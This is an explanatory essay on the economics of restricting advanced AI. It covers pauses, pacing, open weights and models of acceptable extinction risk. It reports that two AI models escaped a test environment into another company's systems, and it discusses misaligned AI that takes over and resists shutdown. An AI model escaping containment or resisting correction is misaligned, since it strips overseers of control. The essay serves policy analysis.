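# Slowing, banning or opening advanced AI: the economics of the welfare trade-offs

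## The policy choices and how economists compare them

The economics of restricting artificial intelligence (AI) deals with three linked decisions: whether and for how long to hold back the most capable AI systems, whether to let anyone download them, and whether to use taxes, subsidies or bans to change which systems companies build. Advanced AI could make people richer and healthier, but it could also put people out of work, help attackers or, in the worst case, escape human control. Economists build small mathematical models of these trade-offs and use them to rank policies. Each ranking holds only under its model's assumptions and is not a forecast of what AI will do.

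### The options

A government can restrict development (making a more capable model) or deployment (putting a model to use). In mid-2026 the US government mostly restricted deployment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the AI company Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that its competitor OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a third and split it into restricted tiers. But a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Nolan also reports that two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A limit on public deployment would not have covered the unreleased system. A halt to development, in turn, can leave existing models in full use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues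 (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest enforcing a halt by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

Other policies target the speed of development. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily halts development above some level of capability, while pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping them. Writers use these terms differently. Lifland and colleagues count a temporary pause as a form of pacing, whereas *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defends pacing as a different idea and argues that halting and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the whole range of policies with a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, and the cap is revised as new information arrives. If the cap is always higher than companies want to go, progress is unrestricted.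 A cap that stays the same for two years amounts to a two-year pause, and one that never rises again is a permanent ban.

How long a restriction should last depends on what society gains by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) analyse an economy in which every year without a disaster lowers the estimated danger of a new technology. If no disaster comes, every sector should eventually adopt it, so the best policy is to delay adoption. A permanent ban would be justified only if the danger stayed high however long society waited.

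Who gets to use a model is a separate choice. Under controlled access, people use it only through its provider, who can monitor them and cut them off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), and anyone can download, run and modify them. Staged release, in which selected users get the model first, lies between the two. In Project Glasswing, described by The Next Web, Anthropic keeps the weights but gives vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws. A provider can loosen or tighten controlled access later, but nobody can withdraw published weights, as Anthropic stressed in a July 2026 statement.

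Policy can also treat all AI alike, for example through a uniform tax on computing power, or favour one kind, through a subsidy for systems that assist workers or a ban on AI in particular sectors. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces part of a July statement, signed by hundreds of economists and technology leaders, that leans towards the second approach by calling for AI to be steered so that it complements humans.

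Several of these options became live proposals in 2026. In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. By December the dispute had moved on to whether to pause AI research or only pace it. Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI progress, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for a pause as soon as possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. AI companies also disagree about openness. Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the support of 235 companies, according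 to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic is not among them. In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, thirty economists and associated experts urge governments to promote open-source AI rather than restrict it.

### The planner's yardstick

To compare such policies, economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise the welfare of everyone counted. No real government behaves like this. The planner is a yardstick, and the usual measure is expected discounted welfare. Acemoglu and Lensman write it as

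$$V = E\left[\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\bigl(Y(t) - D(t)\bigr)\,dt\right]$$

where Y(t) is the economy's output at time t, D(t) is the damage that the technology does, and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model reduces the weight of later welfare. The E stands for an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability; here that means whether a disaster comes, and when. Discounting matters a great deal for slow-moving questions. At 2 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in 35 years counts for about half of the same benefit today. At 5 percent it counts for about a sixth.

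In this formula an extra unit of output is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. Most people would say it is worth less, and economists capture that with a utility function, which converts consumption c into welfare:

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma), sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When γ equals 1, the formula becomes the logarithm, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. When γ equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain from growth has a ceiling. The choice of γ can therefore decide which policy is judged better. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs AI-driven growth against the risk of human extinction. According to a summary by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), his planner maximises the probability of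 survival multiplied by the utility from consumption. If utility has a ceiling, even unlimited growth can make up for only a limited extinction risk.

Models usually represent a risk that lasts for years as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, this produces a probability of about 11 percent rather than 12, because the event can happen only once.

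Gan's paper also shows how much the results depend on the inputs. In his scenario, a policy that puts safety research first and development later lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, from 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The policy looks well worth adopting if those figures are right, but the 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. For a reader who puts the full-speed risk at 2 percent, the policy offers a far smaller gain for a similar loss.

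### Irreversibility

A decision is irreversible if people cannot undo it after learning more. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy has some probability of being unable to abandon the new technology after a disaster. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo make the stronger assumption that the level of a technology can never fall.

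A made-up example shows why this matters so much. Suppose a technology will be useful for ten years. With probability 0.8 it is harmless and brings a net gain of 10 a year. With probability 0.2 it is harmful and brings a net loss of 30 a year. After one year everybody will know which. (Leave discounting aside.)

- Adopting at once, with no way back, brings 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year on average, or 20 in all.
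- Waiting a year, and adopting only if the technology proves harmless, brings 0.8 × 10 × 9 = 72.
- Adopting at once and dropping the technology on bad news, if that were possible, would bring 2 + 72 = 74.

A technology with a positive expected value can still be worth delaying because adoption is final. By waiting, the planner gains option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If society could withdraw the technology at no cost, the planner would have no reason to wait.

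The example also assumes that people will learn about the harm over time even if nobody uses the technology, which economists call learning by waiting. With learning by doing, the harm shows up only when people use the technology or scale it up, so a year of waiting forgoes a year of benefits and yields no new information. Much of the disagreement between models of AI adoption comes from which kind of learning they assume.

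### Why companies may go too fast, or too slowly

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Because firms bear only part of such damage, they can adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first.

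Suppose that a company, rather than the planner, makes the decision in the earlier example. The company keeps the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the harm, so it loses 3 a year when society loses 30. Adopting at once now brings it 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 a year, or 74 over ten years, against 72 from waiting. The company therefore adopts at once, even though waiting is worth more than three times as much to society. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes a general form of this gap between private and social payoffs, which covers firms that escape some of the harm and firms that capture an outsized share of the gains.

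Competition makes this worse. In the example, a company that bears a third of the harm would wait, because waiting is worth 72 and adopting at once is worth 60. But if a rival would take half its business in the meantime, waiting is worth only 36, so the company adopts at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem among AI companies, where all of them might be safer if they slowed down together but any company that slows alone risks defeat. This is also why so many employees of those companies could sign a letter asking the government for help, even if their companies kept moving as fast as they could until it arrived.

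*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) illustrates the gap between private and social returns with a model in which AI systems can be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their owners did not intend. At the AI capacity the market chooses, one more unit costs 0.200 in the model's welfare units but is worth only 0.141 to society. Welfare is highest at about 86 percent of that capacity, and deeper cuts reduce it, so this example supports a cut of about 14 percent rather than a ban. When the model has two sectors instead of one, adding capacity beyond the market's choice can instead raise welfare.

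Companies also have ordinary reasons to do too little. A discovery helps later researchers who never pay for it, and users often gain more from a product than they spend on it. In the model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms use AI to combine ideas from different fields but ignore the value of their findings to future research. Under one condition, they pick combinations that fall short of the social optimum. Openness raises a similar problem. In its statement, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from data on published models that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the owner. Companies open their models mainly for longer-term advantage, which may not match the public's gain.

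An industry can move too fast at the frontier while putting too little effort into safety research or uses that are hard to charge for. A policy that slows everything equally would correct the first problem but make the second worse.

### What the models count for and against restriction

Extinction is the simplest danger to model, since it can be a single number, the chance that everybody dies in each year of AI use. Unknown harms need a more complex model, because the planner has to form a view of how society will discover them. With job losses, much of the damage comes from how fast they happen. Retraining and retirement take time, so an economy may absorb a change over thirty years that would ruin many workers if it happened in three. The wider profession also worries about mass unemployment. Newsday reports that the economists behind the July statement think AI could put many people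 out of work.

The risk of misuse depends mainly on who has access to a model. Anthropic worries that capable models could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that whether withholding a model prevents this depends on who else can supply the same capability, and how soon. Lock-in is a slower danger. Researchers build on what already works, and suppliers and customers grow up around it, so an early lead for systems that replace workers could hold back systems that assist them, even if people would have been better off with the latter. A planner might then want to intervene early, while switching is still easy.

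Restricting AI also postpones its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay only defers economic growth, but the loss is permanent for people who die in the meantime, so irreversibility is also an argument against restriction. Restriction can also discourage innovation that it does not forbid. Gans (2024), an economist who also signed the Mozilla statement, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

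Investors would lose as well. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI. Share prices reflect expected future profits, so a planner who counted both the fall in share prices and the lost output behind it would count some of the loss twice.

The lead that rivals gain from a slowdown is harder to value. A planner who counts everyone in the world equally would see it as a loss only if the leading country would build AI less carefully or use its power badly, as Amodei fears of authoritarian governments. The lead is itself a loss to a planner who counts only the citizens of the country that slows down.

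Finally, restricting release leaves control with a few companies, which can cut off competitors as well as attackers. The Microsoft letter, in the passages Willison quotes, adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that each is a single point of failure if everyone depends on a handful of them.

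## How much extinction risk could faster growth justify

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, first a 2023 working paper) models a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer each year but might kill everyone. The best time to stop depends on the value of a year of life and the ratio of growth to danger. Other writers have asked similar questions under different assumptions, and the extinction risk they find acceptable ranges from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent.

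### The stopping rule

Suppose that consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and that running it carries a constant hazard rate δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the timing drastically. The planner picks T once, all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The planner maximises

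$$e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\bigl(c_0e^{gT}\bigr)$$

where N is the population and ρ the discount rate. Neither affects the best choice of T, because N/ρ multiplies the gains and the losses alike.

One more year of AI lowers the chance of survival by a proportion δ. It also raises consumption by a proportion g, and this raises utility by a proportion g·u′(c)c/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should go on while the gain in utility exceeds the loss of survival, and stop when the two are equal:

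$$v(c)\equiv\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones initially values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years they might have left. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. As people grow richer, v rises, because life gets better while each extra dollar matters less. The AI should therefore run until life becomes too valuable to risk for further growth.

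Jones works through an example with g at 10 percent, about five times the long-run American growth rate, and δ at 1 percent, though he calls his hazard rates "completely made up". g/δ is then 10, so the AI runs until the value of a year of life, v, has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility (γ = 1), v rises by one each time consumption multiplies by 2.7. For v to rise by four, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is about one third.

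With γ = 2, the planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner switches it off after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of a little over 2 percent.

The log-utility planner gains little from this large gamble. Utility rises from 6 to 10 with a probability of only two thirds, so expected welfare is just 12 percent higher than if the AI had stayed off. The choice is also sensitive to the hazard rate. At 1.5 percent a year, the same planner would run the AI for less than seven years, and at 2 percent not at all. At 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, below today's value of life, so planners with γ = 2 or 3 would refuse as well.

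### Why the curvature of utility matters so much

The utility formula given earlier is negative whenever γ is above 1. If death counts as zero, every life would then be worse than death. Jones avoids this by adding a constant ū, which he sets so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},\qquad v(c)=\bar u\,c^{\gamma-1}-\frac{1}{\gamma-1}$$

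If today's consumption is 1 and γ = 2, then ū is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/c. People today have a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. The planner would be risking everything people already have for a gain of at most one sixth. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5, so growth could add at most one twelfth. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk.

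Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a value of 1.5, since most estimates of individual risk aversion exceed 1, but warn that the formula uses one number for both how much people like to smooth their consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept. Nobody knows how closely the two are related. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in income, so they are weak evidence about the value of becoming 55 times richer.

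The risk a person would accept also depends on how much they consume. With γ = 2, an American who consumes half the national average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. If growth reached everybody equally, that person would want the AI switched on even at a hazard of 3 percent a year. Somebody who consumes twice the average would value a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would refuse at 1 percent. A planner who uses the average value of 6 implicitly resolves this disagreement.

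### When AI also saves lives

Jones's second model drops the off switch. The planner either adopts AI for good or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, the extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average. The cutoff is the highest extinction risk at which adoption is still worthwhile:

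| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and therefore prefers higher values of γ.

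With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent, partly because utility has a ceiling. Raising utility immediately from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would be worth a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year also moves people toward the ceiling, which halves the advantage of getting there at once.

Longer lives do far more to raise the cutoff, because the ceiling does not limit their value. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both raise the chance of being alive, and a person who is alive enjoys all of u(c) rather than a small addition to it. The model discounts the future at 2 percent a year, with 1 point for impatience net of births and 1 point for deaths. If the death rate halves, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent, and a constant stream of welfare is worth 67 years of welfare today instead of 50. That would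 justify an extinction risk of 25 percent even if AI brought no growth.

The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, at least when γ is 2 or more, and it would require a great deal of medical progress. Curing some major diseases, as Amodei hopes AI will, would be a smaller change than doubling everybody's life expectancy. And if narrower systems could find the same cures without the extinction risk, those cures would no longer be a reason to accept it.

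A lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. Jones sets the impatience rate 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate. With γ = 2 and no improvement in mortality, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys a future that counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. The total discount rate is then 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, so the future with AI counts for eleven times as much. A result this sensitive to half a percentage point is a poor guide to policy, but it shows that concern for the distant future does not automatically favour caution in a model of this kind.

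### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner use nearly the same method and get a far stricter limit on acceptable risk. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in the economy. If the AI shares human goals and can correct its mistakes, consumption grows at perhaps 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. If it is misaligned, everyone dies at once. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts the AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

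The paper compares this with the risk experts fear. In its scheme, extinction happens if such AI arrives, takes over, and either has the wrong goals from the start or later goes wrong and resists correction. Giving each of these four uncertain steps a probability of one half puts the total risk at 19 percent. The paper gives no estimate of its own, but it notes that several heads of AI companies have mentioned figures of 10 to 25 percent. On that comparison, the planner should clearly refuse.

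The 0.28 percent, however, depends heavily on an assumption about the value of life that they never vary. In their formula, utility falls to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, which they set to 1. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That multiple is hardly plausible, though 47,000 would be a plausible yearly figure in dollars. With risk aversion of 1.5, the multiple makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for the average American. With risk aversion of 2, the value rises to 47,000 years of consumption.

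The table below uses their growth rates and 3 percent discount rate, and changes only the value of life, to Jones's figure of 6.

| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Most of the difference between the two papers comes from the value assigned to a year of life. Jones bases his figure on how much Americans value their own survival, while the other paper's much higher figure results from the choice of units.

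A value of six may still be too low for extinction. Jones's planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equally bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and he concedes that many people would not. Growiec and Prettner make the related point that individuals may accept risks to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, because when one person dies, others carry on. These are good reasons to use a value above six, but a value 70 times higher would need separate evidence.

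Another of their results depends much less on this choice. They ask what share of consumption people would permanently give up to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction from a world growing at 30 percent a year. The answer is 87.5 percent with log utility, and would still be about 80 percent with Jones's value of life. (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk worth $100,000 per person.) An economy growing at 30 percent would make up an 87.5 percent loss in seven years, so their planner is in effect accepting a seven-year delay to the boom in order to remove the risk.

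### Whose lives count

Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so more people means more welfare. In his model, AI can reduce deaths but not change births. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a LessWrong post, instead lets AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, which raises the acceptable extinction risk from 30 percent in the original model to 52 percent. If population growth were high enough, the acceptable risk would reach 100 percent, which makes no sense.

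The post then gives extra people diminishing value, as economists do with extra consumption. A logarithmic version lowers the acceptable risk to 36 percent, and a version in which value diminishes faster lowers it to 8 percent. The 36 percent deserves little weight because it comes from setting the starting population to 1, and the starting level matters when extinction has a value of zero. With eight billion people in the formula, faster population growth would hardly affect the acceptable risk.

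Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, so launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death is below 97 percent.

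This figure depends on a very large medical gain and on valuing a year of life in the 30th century as much as a year of life now. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be a third. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be about 44 percent. Bostrom's fuller models include discounting and diminishing returns to longer life, which he finds often favour waiting longer. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable.

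The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them. Bostrom says he is setting them aside for later work, but the omission still matters to anyone using his numbers. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, so this is a guess, though researchers could test it. His last objection, which doesn't depend on what they find, is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and a calculation of average life expectancy cannot substitute for that consent.

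Some critics reject this way of measuring welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption, total utility or survival alone leaves out much of what makes a life good. A planner might, for instance, care whether people still control their own future, and would then place less value on some of the rich, long-lived futures in these models.

### If the danger changes, or nobody can stop

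The stopping rule assumes that every year of AI is as dangerous as the last. Growiec and Prettner consider several other patterns, including one in which extinction is certain but comes later. With their preferred numbers, the planner accepts AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left after the takeover. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, about 63 years would be enough. Both results depend on discounting, which gives very little weight to people who would have been born after the extinction date. Without discounting, no period of plenty could make up for losing an endless future.

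In another pattern, the hazard grows with the economy, for example because pollution builds up or people slowly lose control over how they live. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses AI unless the link between the two is almost zero. If the hazard levels off, the highest acceptable level is about 0.009 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent under log utility. These limits again reflect the very high value of life, but the direction of the effect would be the same with a lower value, because faster growth brings the hazard sooner as well as the benefits.

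*The AI Dilemma* also assumes that the planner can turn the AI off and keep what it has produced. A planner who stops after 4.5 years must be able to run the new factories and laboratories without it. Growiec and Prettner think that a takeover would be irreversible, because an AI with almost any goal would have reason to prevent people from shutting it down. If they are right, the planner can decide only once, and the cutoffs from Jones's second model apply. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions whether a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans at all. If it might not, the chance of misalignment overstates the chance of extinction.

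The people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI may not count everybody's losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers and a planner. The planner requires a bigger prize before deploying because it counts the damage to both developers, which neither developer does. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

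All these cutoffs also leave out the option value of waiting and the chance that safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Jones suggests using calculations like his once further delay can no longer make the AI safer.

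## Whether delay lowers the total risk

Waiting reduces some dangers and increases others. A yearly risk, such as the chance of nuclear war in a world with large arsenals, builds up for as long as the dangerous situation lasts, so leaving that situation sooner lowers the total risk. A step risk comes from doing something once, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and delay reduces it only if someone makes the step safer in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Other writers call the two kinds state risk and transition risk.

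### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that faster technological progress can lower the total risk even if progress creates the danger, as advocates of slowing it usually assume.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk X. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss) is e^(−X). Technology passes through each level once, so one can also add up the risk level by level:

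$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress. If technology moves through a dangerous range twice as fast, humanity spends half as long there and runs half the risk. Risk in the next few years may rise because new technologies arrive sooner, but the total risk still falls.

A temporary speed-up can lower the total risk only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain in the long run, and the speed-up only changes its date. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain, since it fixes the hazard rate at its current level forever. The paper argues that even a return to the technology of 1924 would largely mean living through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and enough repeats would presumably end in disaster.

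So far nothing in the model explains why the future should become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add safety spending. Society could consume everything that its technology makes possible, but it keeps only a share x and gives up the rest, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky production methods. The hazard rate becomes

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

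where α sets how quickly technology adds danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The paper assumes that β is larger than α. Society can then lower the hazard rate without becoming poorer, if it spends all the gains from growth on safety.

In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner keeps x at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, they value their lives more and extra consumption less, and at some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. The hazard rate then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, and faster growth makes the fall come sooner.

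In their simulation, growth is 2 percent and γ is 1.5. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years later at just under 0.2 percent. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The planner eventually gives up an enormous amount of consumption for safety. Technology would allow consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, but the formulas imply that it grows by only 0.8 percent in the long run.

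Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. In Jones's model, a high γ was a reason to switch the AI off early, because further growth added little to welfare. Here a high γ makes growth safer, because rich people willingly give up consumption they hardly value.

The result has limited force in the debate about AI because it concerns a speed-up of all technologies together, while a pause on AI slows one technology and lets others carry on. The paper also gives an example in which faster growth raises the risk. Suppose that safety tools and institutions improve over time at a rate that does not depend on technology, so that the hazard rate is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance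 of surviving is zero. Most people who want to slow AI believe something similar. They think that researchers and governments need years to learn how to control it, and that faster AI progress does not speed up their learning enough.

The model with safety spending also assumes that governments spend what they should. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risk, even without special concern for the far future. Greater wealth may not close this gap. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. They also say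 their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### When the danger lies in the step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner include step risk by letting the hazard rate also depend on the speed of progress, through a factor Ȧ^ζ. If ζ (zeta) is 1, developing technology twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Jones's models make this assumption. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because several untested systems arrive together and nobody has time to learn from the first. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk.

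Safety spending changes these results. With ζ at 2 and the simulation's other values unchanged, briefly doubling the speed would cut the risk from the stretch of progress it covers by about a third, provided that the planner has already started paying for safety. The planner responds to the extra danger by spending more, and the spending covers a shorter period. This treatment of safety spending is realistic for measures like wastewater monitoring, which can detect a leak from any number of laboratories at once, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. AI safety work probably includes both kinds, so this result is weak support for speed.

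A December 2025 revision of the paper, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains that stopping new steps is rarely the safest policy, because the growth rate that minimises total risk is above zero as long as any yearly risk exists. Stopping would be safest if all risk came from new steps. The result does not settle how long to wait before one especially dangerous step.

### How long to wait

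The following example is the author's illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that the transition to superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone if it happened today, and that safety work halves this risk every five years. People now alive die at a rate of 1 percent a year, and a successful transition would end that. After a delay of t years, the chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the transition is

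$$e^{-0.01t}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr),\qquad p(t)=0.2\times 2^{-t/5}$$

The first year of waiting lowers the transition risk by 2.6 percentage points, and 1 percent of people die during that year, so the wait is worthwhile. Each later year lowers the risk by less, because less risk remains. After about 8 years, when the remaining risk is near 7 percent, the gain from another year of waiting equals the loss.

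| Delay | Remaining risk | Chance of success if waiting costs 1% a year | Chance of success if waiting costs 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 10% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| 8 years | 6.6% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| 15 years | 2.5% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 24 years | 0.7% | 78.1% | 96.9% |

The last column is for somebody who also counts future generations. For them, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 24 years. Somebody who counts only people now alive would find a 24-year delay slightly worse than no delay. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree by 16 years about when to go ahead.

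If safety work achieves nothing, the risk stays at 20 percent and waiting only adds deaths. With a yearly loss of 1 percent, a ten-year pause lowers the chance of success from 80 to 72 percent, so it is best not to delay. Since a pause would not reduce the risk, anyone who finds 20 percent unacceptable would have to oppose the transition altogether. If safety work does make progress, even a short delay is worthwhile at that yearly loss only if the work would halve the risk within about 17 years.

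### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has written on both sides of this divide. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that a utilitarian should maximise the chance that humanity ever uses advanced technology to support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and care much less about the date. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, but the loss is relatively small if the future is long. Suppose that the future lasts a billion years and that its value is spread evenly. A year's delay then loses a billionth of that value, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years.

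In his 2026 paper, which counts only people now alive, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. He gives a formula for the best delay:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets m₀ to 2.5 percent, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. With the 20 percent risk and five-year halving time from the example above, his formula gives a delay of only about two years, which lowers the risk to 15 percent.

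The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate. If the risk falls very quickly, a short delay is enough to remove most of it, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. In the earlier example, with a 1 percent yearly loss, the best delay is just under 4 years if the risk halves every year, 8 years if it halves every five years, and 2.5 years if it halves every 15 years.

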